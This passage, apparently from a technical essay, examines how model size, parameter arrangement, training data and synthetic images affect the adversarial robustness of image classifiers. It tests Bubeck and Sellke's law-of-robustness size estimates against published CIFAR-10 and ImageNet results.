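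The pattern also holds on CIFAR-100. At λ = 6, increasing the width from 5 to 10 lowers robust accuracy from 30.7% to 30.5%. With λ = 12 for width 5 and λ = 18 for width 10, the same increase in width raises robust accuracy from 31.6% to 33.0%.

### Where in the network the parameters go

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Huang, Wang and colleagues varied how a network distributes its parameters. The standard 34-layer WideResNet of width 10 has three stages of five blocks each. The number of filters doubles from one stage to the next, so the last stage contains about three-quarters of the 46 million parameters. Huang, Wang and colleagues used ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 to train 125 networks, one for every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each stage.

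Some networks with about 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million. At about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points between arrangements, more than twice the effect of size in Gowal and colleagues' experiments. The best arrangement had 22 million parameters, with 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages. The standard network had more than twice as many parameters and ranked 45th.

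Picking the best of 125 networks by test score exaggerates its advantage, but the pattern also appeared when Huang and colleagues changed one stage at a time. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages made the network less robust, while removing them from the last stage made it more robust. Changing the width had similar effects. Reducing the last stage's width from 10 to 4 left 17 million parameters and gave about 54% robust accuracy, much the same as the best of the 125. Reducing it to 2 lowered robust accuracy.

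The best network is slightly deeper than the standard one, with 17 blocks instead of 15, but it has fewer parameters because it leaves out the blocks with the most filters. The result is therefore compatible with the benefits of depth found by Xie and Yuille and by Gowal and colleagues. It also shows that total parameter count is a poor predictor of robustness across different arrangements.

*GRAPE* (2026), a more recent method, also varies how capacity is distributed. It starts adversarial training with a small network and adds hidden units during training. The goal is a compact network that is more robust than others that use the same amount of computation. Adversarial pruning usually starts with a large network and removes capacity.

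### Separating size from data

Larger models usually train on more data, which makes the effects of size and data hard to tell apart. For example, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares a range of existing image models and finds that each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the success rate of attacks by about 13 points. It concludes that size gives a fundamental defensive advantage, but the models also differ in their training data and methods. The success rate is also an average over tests such as random noise, masks placed over the image and ordinary image corruptions, most of which don't search for the worst perturbation.

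Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied size and data independently. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, which came from generators of seven different qualities. To the results they fitted the formula

test loss = A/p^α + B/n^β + E,

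where p is the number of parameters, n is the number of training images, and B and E depend on the quality of the images. The loss combines errors on clean and on attacked images. According to this formula, enlarging only the model can remove the first term but leaves the other two.

The best balance between model size and data depends on the quality of the generated images. With one of the better generators, the best use of ten times as much computation is to train a model about 3.6 times as large on 2.7 times as many images. With the worst generator, it is to train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as many images. Using the same amount of training computation as an earlier record model, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 1 point higher robust accuracy with a model a third the size, so the earlier model was too large for the computation used to train it.

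The experiments probably understate the benefit of size somewhat. Bartoldson and colleagues gave stability the same weight in the objective for every network, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the larger networks needed a higher weight.

With few exceptions, these networks were trained on each image only once, so they had little opportunity to memorize noise in individual labels. Larger networks still did better. The law of robustness concerns models that fit their training data below the noise level, so it can't easily explain this improvement. A simpler explanation is that classifying images robustly is complicated enough to take many parameters even without memorization.

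Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however much the model and data grow. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) finds that robustness improves much less than one would expect from the growth in model size.

The attacker's computing budget also complicates these experiments. As *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) points out, many attacks succeed more often with more computation, so tests of a few model sizes at one fixed budget support only limited conclusions. The definition of a fixed budget also matters, because each attack step requires more computation on a larger network.

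### Measuring smoothness instead of accuracy

The law concerns the slope of the function, whereas robust accuracy depends on both smoothness and correctness. Wu and colleagues estimated the slope near the training images by recording the largest gradient of the loss that PGD encountered in its ten steps. At a fixed λ, this gradient was larger for wider networks throughout training. This method measures slope directly, but it measures the slope of the loss rather than of the network's output. The slope of the loss also depends on the network's confidence, and ten steps may miss the steepest places.

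Wu and colleagues explain the result with a theorem about networks with H layers of width m whose weights stay close to their starting values. In such a network, the slope near a training image is at most of order √(mH). But this is only an upper bound, and a later upper bound by Zhu and colleagues levels off as width increases.

The corresponding theorem of Huang and colleagues bounds the expected Lipschitz constant of a network with random weights by the product, over all layers, of

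(√h_{j−1} + √h_j) · σ_j,

where h_j is the width of layer j and σ_j is the standard deviation of its weights. They conclude that wider and deeper networks have larger constants. The part about width assumes that σ_j stays the same as the network grows. Under He initialization, σ_j is √(2/h_{j−1}), so with layers of equal width every factor equals 2√2, whatever the width. The bound still grows exponentially with depth, but Huang and colleagues' own most robust networks have extra blocks in the early stages.

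In 2026, von Berg and colleagues measured class stability, roughly the average distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary, in fully connected networks with ordinary training. They trained each network until it classified 99% of its training images correctly. On MNIST, stability did not always rise with width, which they attribute to differences in training time. The narrowest networks needed up to seven epochs to reach 99%, while the widest needed only two. Cross-entropy training keeps pushing the decision boundary away from the images even after the network classifies them correctly. When every network trained for seven epochs, stability increased with width across the whole range. Stability also increased with width among very wide networks, up to 16,384 neurons per layer, which all needed about the same number of epochs to reach 99%.

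Training the networks for equal time creates a different imbalance, because a wide network that trains for five more epochs after reaching 99% training accuracy probably fits its data more closely than a narrow one that has just reached it. Comparing the very wide networks with each other is cleaner, since their training accuracy and training time were both similar.

A test of the law itself would train networks of different sizes to the same training error on noisy data and then make each as smooth as possible. Shmalo's small experiment with random labels comes closest to this design. In that experiment, wider networks became only slightly smoother.

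*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) fixes a limit on the slope by using CIFAR-10 networks whose Lipschitz constant can't exceed 1. This allows their robustness to be certified instead of tested with attacks. For a given model and dataset, both accuracy and certified robust accuracy level off as training continues. Adding artificial images raises both further, but these gains also diminish without a larger model. Possible reasons include the model's limited capacity and the lower quality of the artificial images.

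## Predicted and actual sizes of robust image classifiers

Enlarging a network usually made it more robust in these experiments, but often by only a few points. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that the networks may have been far too small. Using the law of robustness, they estimate that a robust image classifier needs 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters for MNIST and 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ for ImageNet. The robust ImageNet networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. Bubeck and Sellke stress that their estimates are highly speculative and take "a few leaps of faith".

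### From the theorem to a number of parameters

Their argument has four steps:

1. A network with high robust accuracy on new images has a low training error and a small Lipschitz constant.
2. Its training error is below the noise level.
3. Images satisfy isoperimetry, at least within each class, with some effective dimension d_eff.
4. By the law of robustness, the network therefore has at least about n·d_eff parameters.

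MNIST has n = 60,000 training images, so an effective dimension between 15 and 150 gives an estimate of 900,000 to 9 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiment, good robust accuracy appeared between about 200,000 and 3 million parameters, so the ranges overlap.

Bubeck and Sellke consider the law's prediction far more accurate than that of the classical rule of one parameter per equation, which they say gives around 10⁴ parameters. But with ten classes, the classical rule gives 600,000, well inside the observed range. The MNIST results therefore don't favour the law over the classical rule.

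High robust accuracy doesn't imply a small Lipschitz constant, because a network's output can still change sharply between the images. This may not matter much for the estimate, since being robust within a ball around each of n random points takes about as many parameters as fitting them smoothly. The assumption that the training error is below the noise level is harder to justify. The best possible predictor has a training error at the noise level, and Rice and colleagues' networks were most robust well before they had fitted their training images.

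The number of parameters needed for an exact fit is also proportional to the noise variance σ², which the MNIST estimate leaves out. If 2% of two-class labels are randomly flipped, in line with the noise level that Bubeck and Sellke suggest for MNIST, σ² is about 0.08, and the estimate falls to between 70,000 and 700,000 parameters.

The theorem also uses Euclidean distance, while the experiments limit how much each pixel value can change. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who can change every value by 8/255 can move an image a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74. But a network that withstands this attack is only guaranteed to withstand arbitrary Euclidean changes of up to 0.031, the distance an image moves if a single value changes by 8/255. The number of parameters needed to protect random training points grows with the square of this distance, so using 1.74 instead of 0.031 multiplies the estimate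 by 3,072, the entire factor d.

Finally, the estimate leaves out all constants. With the theorem's known explicit constants, the guaranteed minimum for MNIST would be between one and ten parameters. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the figures of 10⁶ to 10⁷, which are a guess about the true rate.

### How many dimensions images have

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the dimension of several image collections from the distances between neighbouring images. On a surface of s dimensions, the number of images within distance T of a given one grows like T^s. The 20th nearest neighbour is then typically about 20^(1/s) times as far away as the nearest, which is 4.5 times as far in two dimensions but only 1.12 times as far in 26. If T_j is the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at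 that image is

1 / [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σⱼ log(T_k/T_j) ], j = 1, …, k − 1.

Pope and colleagues average the reciprocals of these estimates over the data set and invert the result. The method assumes that images are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood, which nobody can check directly for real photographs. They therefore tested it on dog pictures from an image generator, with only ten of the generator's input numbers free to vary. The estimates were close to 10.

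The table gives their lowest and highest estimates for k between 3 and 20, and the number of parameters that each implies.

| Data set | Training images n | Estimated dimension | n × dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 7–13 | 420,000–780,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 13–26 | 650,000–1.3 million |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 26–43 | 33–55 million |

*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses a different method, based on a diffusion model (an image generator that learns to remove noise), and estimates 97 dimensions for MNIST, with a standard deviation of 18. That would raise the predicted size to 5.8 million parameters. Shrinking the digits from 28 × 28 to 12 × 12 pixels lowers the estimate to about 30 dimensions, so it depends heavily on resolution.

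*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applies eight methods to estimate the intrinsic dimension of images of the digit 1 alone. Seven of the estimates lie between 8 and 15, and the other is 85. The method that gave 85 also gives 26 for a set of face images widely thought to vary in only three ways (two for camera position and one for lighting), so I wouldn't give that method's results much weight.

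These methods all count the directions in which an image can vary locally, which is not the same as the effective dimension in the law of robustness. The effective dimension can be far lower than this count if images differ mainly in one respect, such as overall brightness. It can also be higher if images lie on a small surface, which Bubeck and Sellke mention as a reason to doubt that the published estimates apply to their setting.

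If the effective dimension of MNIST is about 13, the law's extra factor is also only about 13, and unknown constants and logarithms could easily be larger.

### The forecast for ImageNet

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke take n to be 1.4 × 10⁷, roughly the number of images in the full collection. Each image has about 2 × 10⁵ values, and they assume the effective dimension is about a hundred times smaller, around 2,000. They also cite an estimate of about 40 by Pope and colleagues, which would give a prediction of 5.6 × 10⁸ parameters, no more than networks at the time already had.

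The number of images is also uncertain, because most robust ImageNet classifiers train on a subset of 1.28 million images with a thousand classes. The table shows how the predicted number of parameters depends on both choices. The last column is for a collection of 1.3 billion web images.

| Effective dimension | 1.28 million images | 14 million images | 1.3 billion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 33 million | 360 million | 34 billion |
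| 43 | 55 million | 600 million | 56 billion |
| 2,000 | 2.6 billion | 28 billion | 2.6 trillion |

The hundredfold gap between predicted and actual network sizes thus comes almost entirely from assuming an effective dimension of around 2,000. For the usual training set and the measured dimensions, ordinary robust networks are already large enough.

One published trend agrees with the original forecast of 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, but probably by coincidence. According to the formula that *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* fits to existing image models, the success rate of attacks would reach zero at about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ parameters. However, the largest models in the comparison had around a billion parameters, most of the attacks didn't search for the worst perturbation, and the formula is a straight line, which can't continue below a success rate of zero.

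### One parameter per image

Wu, Huang and Zhang suggest that about n parameters may be enough, and they think practice supports this. They say a network with 10⁶ parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10 and one with 10⁷ to 10⁸ can robustly fit ImageNet, which they count as 10⁷ images.

For CIFAR-10, however, 10⁶ parameters is 20 per image, which is within the estimated dimension of 13 to 26, so the observation fits n·d_eff better than n. For ImageNet, the figures amount to 1 to 10 parameters per image, or 8 to 80 if the networks trained on 1.28 million images. The second range includes the estimated dimension of 26 to 43. With effective dimensions this low, rough observations can't distinguish between the two rules.

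They also recommend that a model have about as many parameters as there are training examples, or slightly more. If the data set is too large for its dimension, they suggest discarding examples or padding each one with extra coordinates.

Padding is unlikely to help. If the classifier computes the extra coordinates from the image, it is still a function of the original pixels, so the n^(1/d) bound still applies. If the extra coordinates are random, the model can use them to memorize the training set smoothly, but new images will have different random coordinates. The most robust classifiers built since then have trained on far more images.

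### A billion parameters and a billion images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, ran something close to a test of the ImageNet forecast. Earlier robust ImageNet classifiers had at most about 200 million parameters. Their largest network has 1,013 million, and they trained it on the usual ImageNet images plus DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. The DataComp-1B images have no class labels, so the network learned to match each one to its caption, using a separate text model that stayed fixed.

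Most of the training used shrunken images and weak attacks, followed by a short phase with full-sized images and stronger attacks. This limited the computation to about 12 times that used for the previous best model. Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-sized images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much.

The network reached 71.0% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, when each pixel value could change by up to 4/255. The previous best was 59.6%. Accuracy on clean images rose less, from 78.9% to 83.9%, so the share of correct answers that survived the attack rose from 76% to 85%. Most of the improvement therefore came from greater stability, unlike in the earlier experiments with depth on ImageNet.

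This network has fewer parameters than training images. With 43 effective dimensions, n·d_eff would be 56 billion, about 55 times the network's size. The result shows that good robust accuracy doesn't require n·d_eff parameters when n counts all the training images. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the network saw each web image only about four times and probably didn't memorize the noise in the captions.

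Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the network and the amount of data. The networks are vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Sizes B, L and H normally have about 87, 304 and 632 million parameters. "Images seen" is the number of images shown during the main phase of training and includes repeats. Robust accuracy is measured against a 20-step attack.

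| Network | Data added to ImageNet's 1.28 million images | Images seen | Robust accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 256 million | 52.5 |
| ViT-L | none | 256 million | 54.7 |
| ViT-H | none | 256 million | 54.9 |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 256 million | 56.1 |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 789 million | 58.3 |
| ViT-H | 13 million | 789 million | 60.5 |
| ViT-L | 400 million | 2.56 billion | 62.2 |
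| ViT-H | 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 68.2 |

Replacing ViT-L with ViT-H hardly helps on the original images, but it adds 2.2 points when 13 million more images are available. Larger networks thus need more data to be useful, and Wang and colleagues conclude that network size and the amount of data should increase together.

The ViT-L rows are the most informative about the law. For a network of fixed size that fits below the noise level, the lower bound √(nd/p) rises as n grows. Yet ViT-L became more robust with more data, even when it saw the same number of images in training. This is probably because a larger data set leaves less opportunity to fit noise, so the bound no longer applies.

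The difference between pixel limits and Euclidean distance also seems to matter less here than it could in principle. The billion-parameter network was trained only against limited changes to each pixel. Resisting those changes guarantees protection only against Euclidean changes of up to 0.016, but the network still scored 70.4% under Euclidean attacks of up to 2.

In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) use generated images and report 71.54% on ImageNet under AutoAttack. This is half a point above the result of Wang and colleagues, who tested on 5,000 images, so chance could account for the difference.

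### Synthetic images

The largest gains on CIFAR-10 have also come with more data. The dataset has only 50,000 training images, so researchers use diffusion models to generate millions more. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes adversarial training on such generated images as the leading method.

If every generated image counts towards n, the predicted network size rises in proportion. The table compares this prediction with actual networks, using the highest dimension estimate, 26. Each pixel value can change by up to 8/255. The accuracies come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, except for the one in the last row, which comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025).

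| Network | Parameters | Generated images | n × 26 | Accuracy under AutoAttack, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | none | 1.3 million | 57.2 |
| PreActResNet-18 | about 11 million | 100 million | 2.6 billion | 58.6 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 20 million | 520 million | 67.3 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million | 1.3 billion | 70.7 |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 300 million | 7.8 billion | 71.6 |
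| WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 million | 300 million | 7.8 billion | 73.7 |
| ViT-L/2 | about 300 million | 50 million | 1.3 billion | 75.0 |

The network in the first row is about 200 times as large as predicted, and it is the least robust. All the others are smaller than predicted, by factors of 4 to 240. PreActResNet-18 is slightly more robust than a network that has 24 times as many parameters but was trained only on the original images. Training methods also improved between the older and newer entries, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

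An experiment by Wu, Song and colleagues avoids that problem. They trained the same architecture, a ViT-B with about a third as many parameters as WideResNet-70-16, on different mixtures of original and generated images. Its accuracy under a 40-step attack was 56.9% when trained on only the 50,000 originals and 73.6% when trained on only 50 million generated images. If both networks had fitted their data equally far below the noise level, the law's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant would be about 32 times higher for the second. But the first network saw each image about 1,000 times and the second saw each one about once, so only the first had much chance to memorize its data.

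It's therefore unclear what n should be for a network trained on a mixture. WideResNet-94-16, by Bartoldson and colleagues, is the top entry in the April 2026 version of the leaderboard. It was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, with seven generated images for every original, so each original was used about 1,250 times and each generated image about 1.5 times. If the network memorized only the originals, n is 50,000 and the network is 280 times as large as predicted, but if n also includes the generated images, it is about 1/21 of the predicted size.

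Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network on generated images alone, and it reached 71.7%, so the original images may not be needed during training. The originals still matter indirectly because the image generators are trained on them.

Some of the gains on the leaderboard may not reflect better robustness in general. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether generated training images resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the scores. A stronger attack can also change the ranking. One entry, which modifies the top network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack designed for it. RobustBench therefore lists the result from the strongest known attack as well as the standard one. It also excludes defences that rely on randomness or optimization when classifying an image. Huang, Chen and Lin note that adaptive attacks often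 break such defences.

Robustness can also improve without a larger classifier or more data. Huang, Chen and Lin train the classifier so that its internal features resemble those of the diffusion model that generated the images. This raises both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet without adding computation when the classifier is used. Longer training helps too. Wu, Song and colleagues gained 0.9 points by replacing ViT-B with ViT-L, and another 2.8 by training ViT-L five times as long.

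### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, give a more direct estimate of how large a robust network should be. In the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues for high-quality generated images, the best number of parameters grows like C^0.48 and the best number of images like C^0.52, where C is the amount of computation. Parameters and images should therefore grow almost in proportion, as they do in the estimate n·d_eff.

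The ratio of parameters to images is very different, though. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the 79-million-parameter WideResNet-82-8 with as much compute as the earlier record holder, which had 267 million parameters. They estimate that training takes 7,822·p·n operations for p parameters and n images, so this compute is enough for about 340 million images, counting repeats. That is roughly a quarter of a parameter per image, while n·d_eff gives 13 to 26. The near-proportional growth also has a different cause, since the formula describes networks that are trained on most images only once.

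*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* reports more pessimistic results. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks with 36 to 266 million parameters, varying the loss, the activation, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether to add a million generated images. They then fitted a power law to the best robust accuracy within each range of computation. Robust accuracy grew only as C^0.01, where C is the amount of computation, so ten times as much computation would raise it from 60% to about 61.4%.

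We can learn little about the effect of size alone from this exponent, because extra attack steps and longer training also use computation. The researchers fitted a separate model to predict accuracy from the training settings, and the most useful predictors were generated data, the loss function and the number of parameters. Size mattered more when the training set included generated images. Wang and colleagues later found the same effect with additional real images on ImageNet.

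Later results improved somewhat faster than the power law suggests. The record network of Bartoldson and colleagues used about seven times as much computation as the 267-million-parameter one. The power law predicts a gain of 1.4 points, but the actual gain was 3.0. Part of the difference probably comes from a better balance between network size and amount of data, and from higher-quality generated images.

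Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 images by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Extending their rates of growth from the 79-million-parameter network to that much computation gives a network with a few trillion parameters, trained on tens of trillions of images. This extrapolates over nearly ten orders of magnitude, so it is rough at best. But the resulting network size is about a million times the law of robustness's estimate for the original CIFAR-10 images, and memorization plays no part in the extrapolation.

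People score well below 100% on this test. AutoAttack fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three members of the research team tried to classify those attacked images. Their average accuracy implies a score of about 90% on the whole test set, assuming that they would correctly classify every image that the network did. The scaling law predicts that networks will stop improving close to this level.

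Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid because the attack had made the original class unrecognizable. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, often because the attack had made the image look convincingly like another class. A larger network can't recover a label that no longer describes the image. With the invalid images removed, the network scores 79.5% and the human estimate rises to 96.5%, leaving a gap of 17 points.
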